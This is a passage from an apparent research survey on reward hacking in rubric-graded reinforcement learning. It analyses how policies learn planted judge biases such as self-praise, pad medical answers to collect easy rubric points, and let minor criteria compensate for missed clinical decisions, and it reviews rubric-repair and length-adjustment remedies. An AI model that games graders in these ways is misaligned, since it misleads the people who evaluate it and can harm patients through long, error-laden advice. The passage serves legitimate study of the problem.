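The instruction-following policy trained on self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model compares pairs of answers. Clean training scored 8.5, even though the self-praise policy was much worse at following instructions. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the learned patterns may match the preferences of the Arena-Hard judge. A two-point difference is weak evidence, but if they are right, self-praise can mislead judges outside training too.

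### Why some preferences took hold sooner

Wang, Hao and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a preference sooner when the pattern already tends to occur in good answers. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, before hacking had begun in any run. An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Let $p$ be the share of successful answers that contain the pattern, and $q$ the share of unsuccessful answers that contain it. The odds ratio is

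$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

An odds ratio above 1 means that the pattern is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and below 1 means that it is less common. For example, if 8% of successful answers and 14% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be about 0.53.

Their explanation is that a pattern with a high ratio gets reinforced along with the good answers that contain it. A pattern with a low ratio appears mostly in answers that score low on the rubric, so the clean reward discourages it. In instruction following, the ratios were 1.09 for particular words, 0.86 for the fixed structure and 0.53 for self-praise. In medicine, they were 1.02 for blessing phrases, 0.91 for particular words and 0.57 for self-praise. Within each task, patterns with lower ratios always started later.

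If the ratios were unrelated to timing, both sets of three would still line up this way one time in 36. This suggests a link, but Wang, Hao and colleagues report only one run for each combination of task and preference at the main bonus size. With so few runs, self-praise strongly influences the pattern because it has the two lowest ratios and the two latest starts.

They also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus brought hacking forward, from step 133 to step 70 for particular words in medicine and from step 316 to step 262 for the fixed structure in instruction following. They say that a lower odds ratio still meant a later start at every bonus size, but their figures for these two settings point the other way:

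| Bonus | Particular words, medicine: odds ratio | Hacking began | Fixed structure, instruction following: odds ratio | Hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | Step 133 | 0.88 | Step 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | Step 91 | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | Step 70 | 0.95 | Step 262 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the preference with the lower ratio became established much earlier. However, the comparison mixes two tasks, which may differ in other ways. The ratio for a single setting also varied by as much as 0.12 between runs, so small differences probably mean little. The explanation remains plausible for self-praise, whose ratios are far below the others.

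How common a pattern is at the start of training could matter as much as where it appears. GRPO can't reinforce a pattern until at least one answer in a group contains it, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common the pattern is. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that hacking didn't emerge in two runs because the patterns were rare, since blessing phrases are unusual in instruction following and rigid formats are unusual in medical answers. They expect longer training would have exposed these preferences too, but haven't tested this.

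Once hacking had begun, most patterns spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the pattern's incidence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed structure in instruction following, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. In medicine, particular words appeared in 20% of answers at first and in 60% after another 18 to 29 steps.

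Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the slow spread of the fixed structure to its difficulty. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each pattern in 300 trials, it succeeded 100% of the time with particular words, 98.7% with blessing phrases, 95% with self-praise and 66% with the fixed structure. A policy that often fails to produce a pattern will receive the bonus for it less often, even after finding the pattern. The result fits this explanation, but the evidence is limited to one difficult pattern that spread slowly in one task.

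Planted preferences also differ from the weaknesses of an ordinary judge. The planted bonus is half of a perfect rubric score, and the policy receives it whenever the biased judge detects the pattern. A natural preference for self-praise is probably less consistent and probably depends on the criterion. More importantly, the planted bonus is added to the rubric score, whereas the claims in *OPD Before RL* seem to earn credit in place of missing content. Such a claim adds the most when an answer leaves out a great deal and adds nothing when the answer is complete.

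Self-certification may take hold sooner in ordinary training than it did in CHERRL, where planted self-praise took more than 450 steps to spread. Huang and colleagues say their policy learned to exploit criteria rapidly, especially in the early stages. But they used a larger model and different tasks, and their account isn't limited to self-praise, so this comparison can't settle the question.

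## When the judge applies the rubric correctly and the answer is still worse

Better judges and demands for quoted evidence help only when the verdicts are wrong. If the rubric omits part of what makes an answer good, a policy can meet every criterion and still get worse. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer mentions this and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds instead that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. A judge applying the rubric correctly gives both answers full marks.

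The irrelevant detail doesn't lower the score here, and on another prompt a similar detail might happen to meet a criterion. Over thousands of prompts, a policy that adds more material will therefore tend to score higher, even if readers would prefer shorter answers.

### The same panel with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in their medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. Their panel of three judges, which did not include the training judge, compared the trained policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

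The paper's table of counts, which covers only the 432 prompts with a majority winner both times, gives slightly different percentages. The panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of these prompts (86.3%) when it used the rubric, and the untrained model on 355 (82.2%) when it didn't. The headline figures may cover all 500 prompts, since they equal exactly 429 and 392 out of 500. Either way, the reversal is large. On 304 of the 432 prompts, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

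The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column gives the changes when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the test on HealthBench conversations:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
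| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges found the trained policy's answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. They weighed these changes differently in their overall ratings. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its rating by 1.39 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.74.

The reversal is much weaker on HealthBench. Among the 718 conversations where both panels had a majority winner, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 68%, and the judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put more weight on avoiding faults. That could explain the smaller gain in rubric score, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because those judges never saw the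 HealthBench rubrics and the policy never trained on them. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length compared with 2.8 times on the RubricHub prompts.

The rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in all four of the study's main runs:

| Subject and training judge | Change in overall rating | Length of answers after training |
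|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | −2.26 | 4.1 times |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | −0.95 | 2.8 times |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | −1.65 | 2.4 times |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | −0.31 | 1.6 times |

The second row shows −0.95 rather than −1.02, probably because this comparison uses only GPT-5.4's ratings; the breakdown by judge gives GPT-5.4's change as −0.94. The science run with GPT-OSS-120B came closest to parity, but its policy still won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues say the stronger judge roughly halved the decline, but by their figures it removed 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science. Judge error therefore explains much of the decline in the runs with the weaker judge, and the rubric's omissions probably explain much of the rest.

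### Rewarding content and penalising faults

To find out what the rubrics leave out, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. The table gives each category's share of the total rubric weight and how often the answers satisfied it before and after training:

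| Type | What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A specific claim, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence | A list, such as at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Presence | A style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Presence | Safety advice, such as seeing a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
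| Presence | A topic, such as treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence | A constraint, such as not inventing eligibility rules | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Absence | Correctness, such as no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria carry 8.6%; the rest is unclassified. During training, satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

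With these weights, the gain on presence-based criteria adds about 13.4 points to a score out of 100, and the loss on absence-based criteria subtracts less than 0.2. Even if the trained policy had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, about a third of the gain.

HealthBench's rubrics are less one-sided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based criteria. One absence-based criterion checks whether the answer lists a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. The pattern was similar but the changes were smaller, with satisfaction rising by 8.7 points on presence-based criteria and falling by 0.3 on absence-based ones.

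Satisfaction of the safety-advice criteria more than doubled, the largest gain of any category. A sentence recommending a doctor fits almost any medical question, so it is an easy way to earn points. Yet the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy's answers slightly less safe, so the disclaimers evidently didn't make up for whatever else had changed.

Presence-based criteria carry some information about accuracy. About half of the total weight is for specific claims, and a policy that makes more of the correct ones has learned something useful. But each of these criteria covers only the claim it names. An answer that states the fact about plasma volume and then gives three false reasons for it still earns full credit on that criterion.

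A general criterion for correctness would catch those false reasons, but because it is a yes-or-no item, an answer with six false statements loses no more points than an answer with one. After the first mistake, the policy can keep adding doubtful claims without losing more points on that criterion, and some of them may earn points on others. Criteria against padding have the same weakness.

### Length and false claims

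One objection is that the rubric-free judges simply prefer short answers. Their instructions favour concision, and the average answer to the 500 medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so a lower conciseness rating was almost inevitable.

The fall in factual correctness looks like better evidence of real harm, but this rating also depends on length because it is based on the number of incorrect claims. An answer gets about 5 for one or two incorrect claims, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. Suppose a tenth of a model's claims are false both before and after training. An answer with 10 claims would contain one error and score about 5, while an answer with 30 claims would contain three errors and score 3, even though each claim was just as reliable.

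Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted the individual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints and counted the incorrect ones. Some prompts are harder than others and produce both lower rubric scores and more errors, which can hide the effect of training. To remove these differences, they subtracted each prompt's own average over the checkpoints:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

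Here $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement for prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, such as the number of incorrect claims, and $\bar{x}_i$ is that prompt's average. They then calculated how strongly the adjusted measurements moved together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The figures for length come from all 500 prompts:

| Criteria satisfied | Length | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect |
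|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

As answers satisfied more presence-based criteria, they became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The error rate, meaning the share of claims that were incorrect, was almost uncorrelated with presence-based satisfaction. Since that satisfaction rose during training, a steadily rising error rate would probably have produced a positive correlation. On HealthBench, presence-based satisfaction correlated more weakly with total claims (0.17) and incorrect claims (0.07), and its correlation with the error rate was again close to zero.

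The objection is therefore partly right. These results give little reason to think that individual claims became less reliable, and satisfaction of the rubric's own correctness criteria rose by 2.9 points. But the answers did contain more false statements. This is more than a matter of taste, because any one of them can harm a patient who acts on the advice, even if the rest of it is true.

The four runs also suggest that length doesn't fully explain the drop in ratings. Answers grew more in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B than in the science run with GPT-4o-mini, but the overall rating fell much less, by 0.95 points compared with 1.65. The two runs differ in both subject and judge, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

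This evidence is all correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other, and subtracting each prompt's average doesn't remove that shared trend. They also trained each configuration only once. To show that the imbalance in the rubrics causes the decline, they would need to train otherwise identical policies on rubrics with different balances. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria compensate for failing a critical one, so missing criteria may not be the only cause.

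### Adding penalties

If a rubric doesn't penalise certain faults, the simplest remedy is to add criteria for them. Mahmoud et al. suggest this as a next step but haven't tested it. Earlier results are mixed. He et al. reported success with a criterion against wordy self-evaluation, but their reward was zero if an answer failed any criterion. Gunjal et al. found no difference on HealthBench between policies trained with and without negative criteria.

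In a weighted sum, a penalty works only if it subtracts more points than the fault adds, and even a large penalty applies only once, however often the fault is repeated. Deducting points for each false claim would fix this, but it would make grading much harder, because the judge would have to find and check every claim instead of looking for content the rubric already specifies. Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric instead multiplies the whole reward by a factor that depends partly on relevance and concision.

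### Writing new criteria during training

The faults a policy will develop are hard to predict, so Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training. At each step, the current policy and a control model each answer the same prompt eight times. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, looks for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria. It is also instructed to watch for answers that exploit loopholes. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the prompt's human-written rubric, and GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers.

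They give a mathematical reason for doing this. Suppose the complete list of criteria consists of those in the rubric and some that are missing, and the judge grades them all correctly. Let $g_U$ be the average training update under the complete list and $g_R$ the update under the actual rubric. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

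The left side is the error in the update. On the right, the square root measures how sensitive the policy's output is to changes in its parameters, and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. If a new criterion belongs on the complete list and has the right weight, adding it lowers this upper limit on the error, but the error itself may not shrink.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and measured the results in several ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared whole answers on held-out prompts without seeing the rubric. AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, also compares whole answers, and its length-controlled version estimates how often a model would win if the two answers were equally long. All figures are win rates in percent:

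| Training | Gemini 2.5 Pro | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| New criteria, compared with the untrained model | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| New criteria, compared with the previous step | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

With fixed rubrics, the rubric-free judge preferred the trained policy, the opposite of what Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine. The prompts, rubrics and judge's instructions all differed. Gemini was told to count depth and level of detail as merits, but not to let length influence its decision. A rubric-free verdict depends on what the judge is told to value.

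With fixed rubrics, the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose by 16.4 points, but the length-controlled win rate didn't rise. Criteria written during training brought a modest gain of 2.4 to 3.5 points over fixed rubrics. Most of that gain may not require such criteria, because adding the same general requirements to every prompt gained 2.3 points.

One reason may be that many of the new criteria also reward extra content. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the method added 13 criteria. One rewarded a concise, focused answer, but others rewarded monitoring procedures, a purification strategy, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. Overall, 7.7% of the criteria the method produced were about substance and resistance to gaming.

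*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to deep research, in which a model searches the web, reads pages and supports its claims with citations. Fixed rubrics are likely to be especially incomplete for this work, because their writers can't know what a search will find.

### Learning from excellent answers

A rubric can also fail to distinguish between very good answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers about a girl with pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Both correctly identify a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and recommend antibiotics, and both score 18 out of 20. Only one recommends urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After GPT-4.1 compared the two answers and revised the rubric, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

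Zhang and colleagues argue that mistakes among high-scoring answers matter most, because these are the answers that training makes more likely. Let $u$ be the proxy score, scaled from 0 to 1, and $q(u)$ the true quality of an answer with that score. If the starting model's answers are spread evenly over both scales, the policy that training aims for has an average true quality of

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

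where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ grows very quickly. With $\beta = 0.1$, answers scored 1 count about 148 times as much as answers scored 0.5. Misjudging mediocre answers then does little harm, but failing to separate the best from the merely good limits how far the policy can improve. The formula describes an ideal end point, which a real run may not reach.

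Their method repeats the comparison in the example. It scores a pool of answers with the current rubric, takes the top two, and has GPT-4.1 write criteria that distinguish them. The strongest version uses answers from 16 leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the resulting rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. In medicine, the win rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones, and the HealthBench score rose from 30.0 to 35.1. Refining the rubric with a single pair of weaker answers hardly changed the win rate and lowered the HealthBench score.

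GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the responses for the win rates, without seeing the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences in taste between the writer and the judge wouldn't obscure the comparison. The win rates therefore show how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, which an independent judge might not share. The HealthBench gain is a useful second check, although HealthBench is also rubric-based.

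When comparing two strong answers, the refined rubrics gave a higher score to GPT-4.1's preferred answer only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the initial rubrics. Ties counted as errors, so this isn't worse than guessing, but the rubrics still often failed to separate good answers correctly. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly on both measures. With the refined rubrics, the decline came much later, so refinement seems to delay the problem rather than remove it.

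### Attacking the rubric before training

Refining a rubric using good answers may never reveal how a bad answer could pass, and this is hard to see by inspecting the rubric too. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computer tasks. When they deleted half of the criteria, the average rating of how essential the remaining criteria were stayed about the same, so checking criteria one at a time can't reveal what is missing. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name each rubric's defect, if it had one, and the model classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

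Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, published in October, search for actual answers that exploit the rubric. Each round has two stages:

1. A model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the rubric judge gives full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect.
2. Another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria are intact.

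In one example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the method adds a check for that error. The method stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

They first tested the rubrics on nine collections of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt chose the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, rubrics refined with the *Chasing the Tail* method 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics 77.1%. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%, so having concrete answers seems important. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, which suggests that the method mostly sharpens existing criteria.

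Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used rubrics for 2,000 chat prompts to train three small models. GPT-4.1 judged the finished policies on AlpacaEval, where it compared whole answers and did not apply the training rubrics. These are the win rates in percent for two of the models:

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, length-controlled | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
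| None (untrained) | 16.5 | 15.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Written directly from the prompt | 19.8 | 18.2 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| *Chasing the Tail* method | 23.6 | 22.8 | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| *Rubric Armor* | 25.1 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 33.6 |

For the smaller model, the gains are about the same with and without length control. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, length control reduces the gain from *Rubric Armor* from 11.9 points to 4.7, and the gain from *Chasing the Tail* from 12.3 to 3.0. Longer answers therefore account for much of the larger model's apparent improvement under both methods, though less under *Rubric Armor*.

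Yang, Zhang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking. A more direct test would track the reward and a rubric-free judge's ratings during the same training run, preferably on medical prompts like those that produced the reversal. The method also depends on a model to confirm each defect, so if that model doesn't detect a false medical claim, the attack fails and the gap in the rubric remains.

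## When easy points outweigh a missed clinical decision

One conversation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* consists of a single message: "My baby has a fever." A policy trained on a weighted sum of rubric criteria replied with 10,890 characters, or roughly 1,800 words. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for this conversation. One requires a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist and that doesn't get lost in a long text. The other requires the answer to ask for the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to explain what to do in each likely case. In another example from the paper, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

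A rubric can contain the right criterion and still reward answers that fail it, because under additive aggregation points for one criterion can replace points for another. The paper calls this compensation. In one of its training prompts, a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks for the cause. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, earns 8, and describing whiplash earns 7. An answer can therefore lose 10 points by leaving out the warning signs and gain 15 from two easy remarks.

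If all the weights are positive and the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by a given amount always adds the same reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. Almost any language model can repeat that there was an accident, but deciding how urgently someone needs care takes clinical reasoning that a small model can't reliably do. The policy can therefore raise its reward most easily by meeting the easy criteria. As the paper says, this is an argument about which behaviour the reward encourages, and it doesn't prove that GRPO will produce that behaviour.

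### Coverage and appropriateness

The paper measures the damage with two scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both from 0 to 100. Rubric coverage is the score on each HealthBench conversation's own criteria, the kind of result most published work reports. Appropriateness is the score on the held-out physician-consensus criteria.

Training Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical prompts raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness ended between 24 and 29 for all three training seeds. For the larger Qwen3-8B, it fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the Qwen3-4B runs and saved checkpoints, well over half of the loss came in the first 50 steps. Appropriateness on 300 prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in those steps and reached 23.8 by the end.

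These judgments come from a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not from clinicians. On HealthBench's set of physician verdicts, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It matched the physicians on emergency referrals but did worse on criteria about how complex an answer should be, scoring 0.45 to their 0.57. That weakness is a reason for some caution here, because the trained policy's answers are so long.

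Two judges also compared whole answers without a rubric. Their instructions gave priority to answering the question, followed by suiting the user, being accurate and avoiding unnecessary length. Each judge read 300 pairs of medical answers in both orders, and a win counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times:

| Judge | Untrained model wins | No clear winner | Trained policy wins | Untrained model's share of clear wins |
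|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 93 | 71 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 229 | 55 | 16 | 93.6% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no clear preference in nearly a third of the pairs. Several verdicts in science, dialogue and writing were more favourable to training.

### Editing answers before training

If the reward favours content that is easy to add, this should be visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item from the rubric, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, because the rubric had no criterion against it.

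Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points. A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised it by 1.1 points, so a change of this size is hard to distinguish from noise in the judge's verdicts. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the key recommendation but names one more item would score about 6 points higher.

Deleting the recommendation lowers the score so little partly because, in a rubric with about 30 criteria, one criterion of average weight is worth only about 3 points. Some of the original answers may also have repeated the recommendation elsewhere or never earned credit for it, in which case deleting the sentence would not lower their scores. The average loss of 0.9 includes these cases, so it probably understates what a good answer loses.

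Padding answers with correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item did. It also lowered the share of answers that passed a separate redundancy check by 25 percentage points. A policy that responds to these incentives will write longer answers with more real information, which fits the rise in coverage.

### What the controls rule out

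The researchers then changed one part of the medical training at a time. Trained results below are averages over three seeds of the 4-billion-parameter model. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the untrained model, and a larger coefficient keeps it closer.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
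| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. The grouped criteria, which the judge credits only if every criterion in a group is met, produced answers 50% longer than these shortened ones and scored 7.8 points higher, so length can't be the whole explanation. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't test what would happen at the untrained model's length.

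The strong KL penalty brought the length close to the original, and most of the lost appropriateness returned. The paper attributes this to the policy having almost stopped learning, since coverage rose by only 1.8 points. That is plausible, but the policy also wrote less in this run, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The weaker penalty didn't help. It removed most of the gain in coverage and left appropriateness at 27.9.

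A more obvious remedy is to give the important criteria more weight. The researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria tagged as critical, gave no weight to those that concerned formatting or duplicated others, and turned those that called for needless tests into small penalties. Appropriateness didn't improve. If the original weights had been equal, the critical criteria would have made up only about 38% of the positive weight after these changes.

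The decline also appeared when other judges evaluated the finished policies. Appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4 according to GPT-5.6-luna, and from 78.0 to 69.8 according to Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

However, these comparisons can't show whether Doubao-mini's mistakes contributed to the decline, because it was the training judge for every run with a rubric reward. They may well have contributed, since coverage rose by 17.7 points when scored by Doubao-lite but by 5.5 when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This gap suggests that judges from the Doubao family scored the trained policy much higher than an outside judge would.

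The last control used supervised fine-tuning on about 26,000 responses released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score, so the prompts and rubrics don't inevitably cause the decline. This control also changes the source of the training responses, because the fine-tuned model imitates existing responses instead of learning from its own.

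This control did better on HealthBench than the paper's discussion suggests. The fine-tuned model's coverage was 35.1, as high as that of any reinforcement learning method in the main comparison, and its appropriateness was far higher. But its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. A developer who cares mainly about consultation might reasonably accept that drop.

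### Adjusting HealthBench scores for length

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric even without any training on one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore reports HealthBench scores adjusted for length. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much the score rises with length, and now subtracts that amount. With a penalty rate of $\lambda$ points per 500 characters, the adjusted score for an answer of $L$ characters is

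$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - \lambda\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and a shorter one gains points. The rate is 2.99 for the full benchmark, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of conversations with clinicians.

The adjustment can reverse the ranking of two models. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.1 scored 41.4 with answers averaging 4,049 characters, and GPT-5.4 scored 30.3 with 2,161. After adjustment the scores were 25.4 and 29.1, so GPT-5.4 moved from 11 points behind to almost 4 ahead.

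At OpenAI's rate for the full benchmark, the trained Qwen3-4B's gain of 5.5 points in coverage would offset about 920 extra characters, but the model wrote about 8,700 extra. The exact adjusted score would mean little, because no model in the system card averages more than 4,900 characters and the rate is being applied far beyond those lengths. Still, the gain is small for so much extra text.

On HealthBench Consensus, which consists of the physician-consensus criteria, the rate is only 0.20, so longer answers from OpenAI's models scored very slightly higher. At that rate, the trained Qwen3-4B would have gained 3 or 4 points, but its score fell by 28. This also suggests that length alone didn't cause the loss, though the evidence is weak because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on these criteria and have little room to rise.

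Judges can favor longer answers without rewarding length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges tended to score longer answers to the same question higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But across questions, a group of writers averaging about 230 characters per answer scored 0.875, while a group averaging about 520 scored 0.868. The judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, and more complete answers to the same question tended to be longer. These answers were very short, so the result may not apply to answers of 10,000 characters.

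If that is right, adjusting for length removes some credit for useful content along with the credit for padding. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a similar point about its own adjustment. It estimated the effect of length by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers, then applied the estimate to ten models. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the paper treats the adjusted scores as a sensitivity check and doesn't claim to have removed the influence of length.

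Developers can also adapt to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating models for HealthBench Professional. The system's developers added a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters to its instructions, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789. But answers below 2,000 characters scored 0.47 on average, against 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, apparently because the shorter answers left out required content.

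Length adjustment also helps in comparing ways of combining criteria. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model with 31 billion parameters. During one stage of its training, the team compared a weighted sum with one overall rating for the whole rubric. These are the scores after 200 steps:

| Reward | HealthBench Hard | Hard, length-adjusted | HealthBench Professional | Professional, length-adjusted |
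|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall rating | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

The weighted sum did better on both tests before adjustment and much worse after it. Its answers grew to about twice the length of the others and met 89.6% of the positive training criteria, compared with 72.9%. The NAVER team suggests that an overall rating stops rising once more detail no longer changes the judge's impression, whereas a sum keeps rising with every additional criterion met. They chose the overall rating for their model.

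The team trained most of its configurations only once and didn't report scores on the physician-consensus criteria. Still, another group using a much larger model found that the choice of aggregation strongly affected how the policy wrote.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

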